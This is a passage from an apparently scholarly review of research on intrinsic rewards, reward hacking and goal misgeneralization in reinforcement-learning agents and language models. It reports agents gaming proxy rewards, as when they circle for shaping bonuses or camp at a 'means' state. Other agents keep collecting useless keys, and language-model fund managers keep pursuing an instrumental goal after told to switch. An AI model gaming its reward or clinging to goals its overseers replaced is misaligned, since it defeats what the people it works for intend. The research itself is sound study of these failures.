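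Different evidence would reveal each fault. To find out whether people strive too much, a researcher has to compare what they give up for the last hour of practice with what they gain from it, as with the last hour of a pup's play. To find out whether they strive for the wrong thing, she has to separate the signal of skill from the skill itself, for example by letting a game's numbers rise while the player learns nothing, and see which one the player follows. Idle games are already a crude version of that experiment, and some players followed the numbers. Nobody has made the comparison for the last hour of practice, because for most adult pastimes no one has measured what an hour of practice adds to a person's life.

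## Evolutionary and mathematical models of drives that exceed their use

A programmer can measure how much practice helps a simulated agent, because the programmer defines success and can run the same life hundreds of times. Simulations can therefore address whether a creature is fittest when it finds only fitness rewarding, a question that field studies could not address.

### Searching for the best reward

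Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a search problem. They start with an agent that learns by trial and error, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness score for each complete life. The agent learns only from a reward function, which gives a number for each situation. The researchers try many reward functions on the same agent and look for the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

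r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a whole life under reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and the chance events within them.

The model has two searches, one inside the other. The outer search, over reward functions, stands for natural selection and can pick up whatever is true of every environment, such as that food comes in boxes. The inner search is the agent's own learning, which picks up what is peculiar to one environment, such as which corner the box is in. One candidate in the outer search rewards fitness alone, say with one point per child. Since this candidate is one of the options, the best reward function must do at least as well, and it might do better.

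In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, the food stayed for one step and then escaped. An open box closed with a probability of one in ten per step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

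In both versions, the best reward function gave the highest rewards for having just eaten, but it also favoured opening a box. Where food was always available, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 for a box it had just opened, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for eating and slightly less than zero for its other hungry moments. Where food came late, the bonus was much smaller, only 0.04 more than the agent got for doing nothing useful. It was still enough to make agents spend the half of their lives before food appeared running between the boxes and opening them. When food arrived, they had already learned how to get to it. This is White's argument about gaining competence before a crisis, with hunger as the crisis.

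Agents rewarded only for eating tended to stay by one box until it closed, while agents with the best reward function went back and forth between the two boxes and ate more. The researchers had chosen the closing probability so that going back and forth would be better, so the size of the advantage means little outside this grid. A more general finding is that some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents open boxes even more often than the best one did. Those agents got less food because they did not stop to eat after opening a box, so the search rejected these excessive drives to play.

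### What extra rewards make up for

In the second experiment, the agent can plan ahead but misunderstands its world. Three dead-end corridors lie side by side, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It also plans as if it needed to know only which square it is on, so it expects food in places where it once found some, including the place it has just emptied.

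The reward functions in this search had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is zero for an action the agent repeats at once, and approaches b for one it has not taken for a long time.

| Reward | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on neglected actions (b) | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
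|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating did much worse than agents that wandered at random, because they got stuck waiting for food that was not coming. The best reward function gave almost seven times as much weight to neglected actions as to food. Agents with this reward function were just as mistaken about where the food was, but they kept moving through the corridors and so kept finding it.

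Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limits. In the grid with boxes, the agent's life is too short to learn the best behaviour from meals alone. In the corridors, its picture of the world is wrong. An agent with plenty of time, an unchanging environment and an adequate way of representing it would eventually learn the fittest behaviour from a reward for fitness alone. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about people in 2006. They argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, and that wanting food and sex for their own sake is an evolutionary advantage only because nobody has that understanding.

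Selection should therefore give limited learners drives that are not tied to immediate use. Singh and colleagues also see no sharp line between play and other rewarding activities. Sex leads to offspring more directly than a childhood game does, but both are only predictors of reproductive success.

The corridors also show how a well-chosen drive could go wrong. Suppose the worms began to appear in only one place, one after another. An agent that stayed there and ate at every step would earn a reward of 0.147 per step, with nothing for neglected actions because it would be repeating the same one. An agent that kept touring the corridors, taking each action about once every twenty steps, would earn about 0.94 per step, so the drive would keep leading it away from an unlimited supply of food. Singh and colleagues did not run this version, but the result follows from the weights they report.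 The drive would fail the test of changed surroundings even though a search for maximum fitness had produced it.

Both experiments are very small, and the researchers decided in advance what a reward could depend on. If they had left out the number of steps since an action was last taken, their search could not have found a preference for actions not taken recently. The experiments show that selection could favour such a drive and under what conditions, but not that it did so in any animal.

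### Three formulas for competence

Engineers can rarely search through thousands of reward functions, so they usually write competence rewards by hand. A written formula is easier to study than a human volunteer because anyone can work out what happens to the reward once the skill is complete. The three formulas below are among those that Lintunen and colleagues matched to the facets of competence.

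The reward closest to White's effectance comes from a system called RIDE, which Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel published in 2020:

impact reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

The agent acts in situation s and ends up in situation s′. φ is a learned summary that keeps the features the agent can influence and leaves out the others, so a passing cloud doesn't count. The top of the fraction is the size of the change the agent has made, and N(s′) is the number of times it has been in the new situation. For the same change, the reward on the fourth visit is half what it was on the first, and on the hundredth a tenth.

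This reward fades with repetition rather than mastery, so an agent that reaches a situation a hundred times by accident loses as much of the reward as one that gets there by skill every time. If the programmer restarts the count of visits with each new attempt at a level, the reward returns, however well the agent knows the level.

Learning progress corresponds to growth in capacity. In CURIOUS, a system that Cédric Colas and colleagues built in 2019, a simulated robot arm learns to manipulate cubes. The goals fall into groups, and the agent tests itself on each group from time to time. Its competence C in a group is its recent success rate, and its learning progress LP is the rate at which C is changing. The probability that it practises group i next is:

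p(i) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / (the sum of |LP| over all groups)

where n is the number of groups and ε is a small constant that gives every group an occasional turn. Suppose there are three groups and ε is 0.1. The agent's success rate has risen from 40 to 60 per cent in the first group, stayed at 98 per cent in the second, and slipped from 90 to 80 per cent in the third. It will then practise the first group 63 per cent of the time, the second 3 per cent and the third 33 per cent. The vertical bars mean that a loss counts as much as a gain, so the agent goes back to skills it is forgetting.

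Interest in a mastered skill therefore disappears almost completely, as White's theory predicts and as an efficient learner needs. If every skill were mastered, all the LP values would be zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, so the programmer has to decide what the agent should do in that case.

In practice the problem may never come up, because measured success rates vary by chance. Over 100 tests, the measured rate typically varies by about five points for a task with a true success rate of 50 per cent, but by only one point for a task with a true rate of 99 per cent. An agent that had learned everything it could would keep practising, and would tend to prefer tasks with success rates near 50 per cent.

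The third formula rewards closeness to a goal that the agent has set itself. It comes from a 2018 system called RIG, by Ashvin Nair and colleagues:

goal reward = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

where g is the goal. The distance carries a minus sign, so the highest possible reward is zero, which the agent earns when it is exactly where it meant to be. This is the facet of performing well, and it doesn't fade. The thousandth perfect result earns as much as the first. RIG still moves on to new goals, but only because a separate part of the system draws them from a range of situations it can imagine. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a new goal to an old one.

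### Getting bored with a goal

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes what would happen without such a separate part. An agent that has learned to reach the rewarding end of a maze will stay there and keep collecting the reward if the game continues. If moved back to the start, it will retrace the same route. If it chose its own goals, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach.

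He proposes that an agent should instead choose goals by how much better it expects to do than its current estimate:

U = V − V̂

V is the goal's value to the agent, the total reward the agent can actually expect from pursuing it, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. V̂ is the agent's current estimate of V. While the agent is still finding its way through the maze, V is higher than V̂ and the goal is attractive. Once the estimate is accurate, U is zero and the agent turns to something it can't do yet.

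Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, where α lies between 0 and 1. When the estimate is perfect, only αV remains, so a mastered goal loses all its pull only if α is zero. He suggests that people may differ in α: someone who replays a finished level for the pleasure of winning would have a high α, and someone who quits the game for good after beating it would have a low one. He has not yet developed the idea into a practical algorithm, so nobody knows how well such an agent would behave.

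With learning progress and with U, as in White's account, interest in each particular goal ends but the search for another goal does not.

Some competence rewards don't make the agent leave the first thing it finds. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, discusses empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. An agent rewarded for empowerment may spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings, since it can produce any of them at will. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and thinks it affects every reward based on information. A fair die, for example, supplies the same amount of new information on every throw.

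Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve the problem, so he proposes changing its surroundings. Every action would use up energy, and an agent low on energy would control its movements less precisely. That would reduce its empowerment, so it would have to leave the switch and find food. Its behavior would resemble that of the hungry monkeys and deer that stopped playing, but the mechanism is different because the agent would leave the switch only when it could no longer work it properly. Belikov has proposed these experiments but has not reported results.

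### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

An extra reward can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. The engineer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be anything. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ must then be:

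F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 by which the agent values each later step slightly less. With an extra reward of this form, whatever behaviour was best before is still best. Engineers call the method potential-based reward shaping.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. If a robot has to climb from a hall to a landing and then to a charger upstairs, an engineer might set the potentials of the three places at 0, 5 and 10. The robot then gains 5 extra points by climbing to the landing and loses 5 by going back down. The extra rewards around any loop add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), so the robot can't gain anything by going in circles. When γ is below 1, the discounted extra rewards along an endless path add up to minus the potential of the starting point. Nothing the robot does can change that total, so the total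 can't affect which behaviour is best.

Now suppose the engineer simply gives the robot 5 points each time it arrives on the landing. Each trip down to the hall and back earns 5 points, so three trips earn more than the 10 points for reaching the charger. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the rider for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles without reaching the goal.

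*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts direct rewards, which depend on how high some quantity is, with potential-based rewards, which depend on how much it has improved. The contrast recalls the facets of competence. Suppose the quantity is the agent's own skill. With γ equal to 1, an agent rewarded for gains and penalised equally for losses would get no net reward from forgetting a skill and relearning it. If it were rewarded for the size of the change in either direction, as in the CURIOUS formula, it would be rewarded both times. CURIOUS avoids this because it uses learning progress only to choose what to practise.

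Gershman's proposal also has the safe form. It adds up prediction errors, each of which is the goal's reward plus γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), so the agent's value estimate, V̂, serves as the potential. As long as this estimate stays fixed, the best route to a given goal is unchanged. The agent loses interest in the goal because the estimate improves.

Ng and colleagues also proved that their condition is necessary. Any other kind of extra reward can lead an agent away from the best behaviour unless the engineer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless.) This raises the question of why evolution, or an engineer, would use any other kind of extra reward.

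Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of value. The robot in effect starts with a high estimate of the landing's value, which experience gradually corrects. Similarly, with the boxes, the best reward function that rewarded only eating slightly penalized hunger, so untried actions looked good by comparison and the agent explored until it had tried them.

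Singh and colleagues therefore argue that potential-based shaping can't serve as a lasting drive. Its influence fades as the agent learns, so an agent might have stopped opening the boxes by the time food appeared in them. It also preserves the best behaviour under the original reward, and in the corridors the best behaviour, given the agent's beliefs, is to get stuck. A reward that helps such an agent has to change which behaviour the agent regards as best, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do.

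Without the guarantee, some conflict between the drive and its function is nearly unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a substitute reward as unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true one. When an agent is free to choose any mixture of actions, two rewards that rank behaviour differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so gives no guidance. This result applies broadly, but it shows only that some change in behaviour would raise the substitute and lower the true reward, not that an agent would make that change or lose much by it.

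### When the means pays better than the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how large the loss can be, using an example with three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and tries to leave, succeeding at each step with a small probability, here 1/100. It then reaches a means state, where it earns −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move on to an end state, which earns 20 and sends it back to the common state.

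A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or 19/102 ≈ 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is stay in the means state, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the reward function's designer mistakenly gave the means state a reward of 1, because reaching it is a good sign. Under this reward, cycling earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the means state earns 1. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stay there and never return to the end state. Its true reward will be −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

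If the means state is credited with x, cycling yields (x + 20)/102 per step and staying yields x, so staying is better once x exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198. An agent with a credit of 0.19 behaves perfectly and one with 0.20 fails completely, so testing the first would give a designer no warning about the second.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make it so sensitive:

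1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states are valuable because of what they lead to, and the agent can visit them often, but the reward there is well below average.

Changing one feature at a time shows what each contributes. In every row of the table, the reward function wrongly assigns 1 to the means state.

| Version of the example | Cycling, as credited | Staying, as credited | The agent's choice | True reward per step |
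|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 1 | Stays | −1 |
| Chance of leaving the common state is 1/2 | 5.25 | 1 | Cycles | 4.75 |
| Staying in the means state is impossible | 0.21 | – | Cycles | 0.19 |
| The means state truly earns 0 | 0.21 | 1 | Stays | 0 |

The same mistake does no harm when the agent can return to the end state quickly or when it can't linger at the means. In the last version, the agent still gets stuck, but it loses only about 0.2 per step compared with cycling.

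Marklund and colleagues also explain how careful engineers can make such a mistake. Engineers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people choose the clip with more reward, but people also consider where each clip is heading, just as someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health rather than the taste. If all the choices are between single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough of them, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, with a leaving probability of 1/100, an agent trained on that reward will stay at the means whenever the end state is worth more than about 1.01. Cycling is worthwhile only if the end state is worth more than 1, so the agent wrongly stays at the means in almost every case where it should cycle.

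In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key and finish the level. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### How small a mistake, and how general a theorem

The main theorem covers slight mistakes, in which the agent's reward blends the true reward with the value of each state. However small the share of value, an agent that maximises this blend will stay at the means, provided the end state is worth enough and hard enough to get back to. With the numbers used here, a share of about 6 per cent is enough.

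This is compatible with a result that Langlois presents in a post on the forum LessWrong, that a slightly wrong reward leads to only slightly worse behaviour, for a suitable definition of "slightly wrong". The two results measure mistakes differently. If no state's reward is off by more than d, an agent that maximises the wrong reward loses at most 2d per step on average. In the three-state example, the means state's reward is off by 2, so the agent could lose up to 4 per step. It loses about 1.19, which is large only compared with the 0.19 that the best behaviour earns. Similarly, a 6 per cent share of value is small as a proportion but amounts to more than one point, because a step in the means state is worth about 19 points more than a step in the common state.

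The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect other environments with the two features to be sensitive in the same way, but they leave a general proof for later work. They also think their definition of conflation, an exact blend in fixed proportions, is probably too strict for real reward functions. The theorem also applies only to an agent that fully maximises the wrong reward. A real agent may stop learning long before that point, or may learn a goal that differs from its reward, as the door-opening robot did.

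### Selection, fading rewards and new things to master

Human practice plausibly has both features. People have children rarely but can practise any day, and practising uses time and energy but produces no offspring at the time. A fixed, permanent reward for practice would therefore be dangerous if it were set too high. Selection should have kept it below the threshold, just as the search among the boxes rejected rewards that made agents play so much that they failed to eat.

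But the threshold depends on the surroundings. Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1/10 instead of 1/100. A cycle then takes 12 steps, cycling is credited with 21/12 or 1.75 per step, and an agent that gets a credit of 1 at the means will keep cycling and earn close to the maximum. Selection would not favor reducing the credit, and it would favor keeping it if the credit also helped young agents learn the route. If the chance of leaving later fell to 1/100, an agent with the same reward would stay at the means. Its drive would have outrun its function without growing, because the end had become harder to reach.

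A fading reward gives some protection against the agent settling at the means state. Suppose the credit there is 1 on the first visit and is divided by the square root of the number of visits after that, like the impact reward. By the 25th visit it has fallen to 0.2, about what the agent gets from cycling, and it keeps falling. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will not settle there, so the mistake wastes only a few steps.

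The protection depends on there being few means states. If the agent can keep moving to new ones, each worth 1 on the first visit, it can earn 1 per step for as long as the supply lasts. It gets bored with each of them, as White said it should, but still never returns to the end state. Players of Soulslike games may be in the same position, now that an industry produces many new challenges.

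## Experiments on trained agents that keep pursuing a means

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a simple maze game, with keys and chests, in which an agent might learn to pursue the wrong thing. The agent picks up any key it walks over and opens any chest it reaches while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. These mazes had enough chests to use every key, so an agent did very well if it collected all the keys it could find and visited chests along the way.

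The agent then faced mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. It still went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

This behaviour appears to meet all four tests. Keys give no reward in themselves, the agent goes on collecting them after it has enough, the surroundings have changed, and the detours reduce its reward. The loss is usually small. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of every later chest by about 10 per cent. The agent loses much more when it chases the display, because it never opens the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues give no figures for how often either happened.

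The only similarity between this agent and a person who practises a skill is that collecting keys, like practice, was a means that nearly always helped where the agent learned it. A key is an object, not a skill, and nobody rewarded the agent for competence. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because picking up keys is a denser signal than opening chests, and the two went together in training. Each opened chest uses up a key, so the agent must pick up at least as many keys as it opens chests, and it always gets the key first. This explanation is plausible, but the training mazes also never gave the agent a reason to leave a key behind, and that alone might explain the behaviour.

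### Habit or goal

The agent may be pursuing keys as a goal, or it may only have a habit of walking to them. Psychologists distinguish the two with a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines predict the future, describes the procedure in rats. A rat learns to work for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it is full and watches whether it keeps working when no food arrives. If it stops, it was working to get the food, but if it continues, the action was a habit that the situation triggers whatever the result is now worth. Reinforcement learning researchers usually model goal-directed action with an agent that looks up what its actions lead to, and habit with an agent that stores only how good each action has been.

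The keys-and-chests test resembles a devaluation test, since surplus keys lose their value. But a rat that has been fed until full has some experience of being full, whereas the maze agent had never seen a maze with too many keys. Its network also had no memory and chose each move from the current picture alone, so it could not learn from experience that the extra keys were useless. A person who kept picking up keys for a week after noticing that they opened nothing would be much better evidence of a drive that had outrun its function.

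Langosco and colleagues examined the internal workings of an agent in another game, CoinRun, where it runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin always lay against a wall at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, and the coin did not noticeably change them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall.

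Running past the most highly valued spot looks like a habit. But this kind of agent uses its critic only during training, to adjust the actor, and chooses its moves without it. It is therefore unclear whether the agent had one thing it valued, so it is harder to tell whether the behavior is a habit or goal-directed than it would be in a rat.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal measure of how likely it is that a path came from an agent pursuing a goal rather than from a simple device that reacts to the square in front of it. They tried it on scripted paths in a grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position got a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered at random got 0.07. The measure separates skilled pursuit from blundering, but it would not separate a goal from a skilled habit, because an agent that walks to keys by the shortest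 route out of habit leaves the same path as one that values them.

### Teaching an agent that keys can be useless

If the agent errs because it has never seen a useless key, a few examples might correct it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and the agent then went for the coin far more often in the test.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests game and tested smaller shares of corrective mazes. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while corrective mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training on a random mixture, the agent kept collecting more keys than it needed until about 10 per cent of the mazes were corrective. In a different maze, where a mouse had to follow a piece of cheese rather than the dish it usually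 sat on, about 1 per cent was enough.

Rare examples can fail to correct an agent because standard training maximises the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of mazes have too many keys. An agent that scores 0 in all of those mazes lowers its average score by at most 0.01, so training can get within 0.01 of the best possible average without correcting how the agent behaves in them.

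Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training against worst-case regret, where

regret in a maze = the best score possible in that maze − the agent's score there

A second program looks for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on them, instead of drawing mazes at random. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in mazes full of keys, so the program gives it more of those mazes until it stops wasting time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent can see the whole maze and training brings its worst-case regret within a small amount of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of mazes will be within that amount of the best possible.

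In practice this depends on knowing the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, their most flexible method worked even if only one maze in 100,000 was corrective. Real tasks rarely allow an exact calculation, so the researchers also estimated the score from the best the agent had achieved in each maze. With these estimates, the same method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent seldom does well by luck where chests are scarce, so the estimates there were too low, and the program underestimated regret and skipped the mazes the agent needed.

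### A useless key in a language model's maze

Langosco's agent learned about keys from the game, whereas a language model's training text already includes information about keys before the model is tested in a maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors.

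When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it. The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were wrong, and a random wrong move would quite often bring it nearer the key anyway.

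In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3 per cent of about a hundred runs, which is more than chance would produce if it otherwise chose each path half the time. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key but do not report how often the model took that path in those runs, so part of the preference could be for the path. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. That gap could easily be luck, and since both paths were equally short, taking the key need not have lengthened the route.

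Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because keys so often lead to progress in games. If so, the useless key is a poor example of a means that became an end, because the model never had to learn in these grids that keys are useful. It would be acting on an expectation it already had, like a person who tries every door handle in an unfamiliar house.

Some of the wrong moves may also have been plain mistakes. In grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched that map. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that such agents sometimes have the information they need but fail to act on it correctly. Neither kind of error explains why a model would favour the key. Replacing the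 key with a meaningless letter would help to show whether the model favours it because of text about keys in its training data or would favour any odd object on the map.

### Old goals after new instructions and new training

None of these agents had much chance to adjust. Other experiments give an agent one goal, end it, and give it another.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained most of them for another 3 million steps to find a different object. Afterwards they put pairs of objects in new mazes, recorded which one each agent went to, and converted the results into preference scores. Across 108 agents, colours and shapes that had belonged only to the first goal still scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never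 trained on them.

Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. In a simplified version that treats all features alike, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises both values equally until their sum reaches a target, say 8.

| Training so far | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of a blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
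| Blue diamond | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Training on the red cross does not change the blue diamond's value, because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In the last row, the diamond shape already supplies half of the target, so red gains less than it otherwise would, and the old goal ends up worth more than the new one. The real agents showed both effects that produce this result, since shared features grew stronger and also limited the learning of new features.

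But the second-stage mazes in this part of the study contained only the new object, so an agent that still preferred blue diamonds never lost time pursuing one. The experiment therefore shows that a goal can survive training that neither rewards nor penalises it, but provides little evidence about goals that training penalises. The preferences were fairly consistent, and scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in about 90 per cent of the rest. This consistency does not show that the preferences are goals, since a set of habits of different strengths would rank objects just as consistently.

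Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested language models for what they call intrinsification, in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. The models ran a simulated investment fund. In one version, the prompt told them to cut the fund's carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a certain size, they were supposed to notice and switch from polluting stocks to clean ones. All four models, which date from 2024, strayed further from the emissions goal after a longer profit phase.

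*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test on newer models with the goals reversed, so that cutting emissions came first and profit second. They consistently recognised that the goal had changed, but most failed to follow the new one perfectly. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably dropped the old behaviour within ten steps. Many of the models also strayed during the first phase, so some of these failures may have come from general unreliability rather than a tendency to keep pursuing an old goal.

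An agent that knows its goal has changed but carries on as before seems to be acting from habit. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) set out what a habit should look like in a machine. The agent should know which action earns which result, and should keep repeating a worthless action only after long training. The fund managers roughly fit that description, if a long first phase counts as long training. Schulz and Scheuber warn, however, that a language model's training text includes many descriptions of habits, and the model might reproduce the pattern from them. They also distinguish a lasting change in a model's weights from a change that depends on the text in its context. The fund managers' goals were all in that text. Arike and colleagues found signs that models increasingly continue the pattern of their own earlier actions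 as the text grows. A new conversation would not contain those actions, so there would be no pattern to continue.

### After the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), a paper from research on how children take on their parents' values, contains the clearest experiment on what happens when a reward stops. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. The caregiver then leaves, and the agent continues learning without that reward.

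An ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the green square, which was sensible because walking now brought a penalty and no reward. This result also matters for interpreting the frozen agents in the mazes. An unrewarded habit can disappear quickly if an agent keeps learning, but an agent that stops learning when its surroundings change will keep its old behaviour whether or not it has any drive behind it.

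Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second agent an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the agent received those predictions in place of the real thing:

total reward = cost of moving + caregiver's reward (while present) or predicted reward (once absent)

This agent kept going to the green square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could even adapt to grids with more obstacles than it had met before, because it was still learning from the predicted reward. Its behavior was therefore more than a habit, since the agent still had a goal and could find new ways to reach it.

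The two agents behave as the two old theories of the sailor who misses the sea would predict. The first follows Hull's rule that a learned reward fades when nothing renews it. The second keeps pursuing the means, as Allport thought adults do. The engineers built the second agent to behave that way, so it shows one mechanism that would be enough to produce such a motive, but not that the motive would arise unaided.

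Whether the second agent's behaviour outruns its function depends on what we take that function to be. If going to the green square was only a way to earn the caregiver's reward, the behaviour has outrun its function, because the agent is now penalised for every step and gets no reward. If the caregiver wanted the agent to keep going there permanently, the agent is working as intended, like a child who goes on sharing when no adult is in the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner take the second view.

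They also show how the arrangement can fail on either view. When they trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose after the caregiver left, while its visits to the green square fell. The agent had found loops of movement that the faulty network scored highly, and with no caregiver to correct the network, more learning only made the agent better at earning the wrong reward.

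In another version, the agent had to move a boulder out of another player's way, and the caregiver rewarded it when that player reached the goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real parent might well praise the child as soon as it moved the boulder. They expect that an agent rewarded this way would learn to treat moving boulders as the aim. They did not run this version, but the error would resemble the one in the keys and chests experiment, except that the teacher would cause it.

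### Switching off a competence or curiosity reward

These agents all pursued objects, places or profits. The most direct test would be to train an agent with an explicit reward for competence or curiosity, switch that reward off, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. No such experiment appears to have been published. Without one, there is no direct evidence for or against the claim that competence rewards leave a lasting drive in trained agents.

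Researchers have come close for other reasons. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone, rewarding them for situations they failed to predict, and found that they made progress in games without any score. The question there was how far curiosity could take an agent while it lasted. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) describes an agent whose total reward is

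β × curiosity reward + task reward

and reduces β to zero as training goes on, so that the agent explores early and concentrates on the task later. That is half of the missing experiment. The other half would be to put the finished agent somewhere new and compare its wandering with that of an agent that never had the bonus.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to agents that work from images and text. Giving that reward a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 produced the best results, while a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from its task. This is a kind of overshoot, but the agent was still being rewarded for exploring.

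*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) let language models explore first and introduced rewards afterwards. These models performed slightly better than models that had rewards throughout, much as Edward Tolman's rats made good use of a maze they had explored before it held any food. The result supports White's idea that exploration is useful later, but it does not show whether the models would have kept exploring once they no longer needed to.

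There is also evidence that a curiosity reward can include its own stopping point. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a reward learned over many simulated lifetimes, each with one hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout that lifetime. The learned reward encouraged an agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to stop exploring and keep returning there. This counts against the idea that a drive to explore must overshoot, although a reward fitted so closely to worlds with one goal might stop an agent too early in a world with two.

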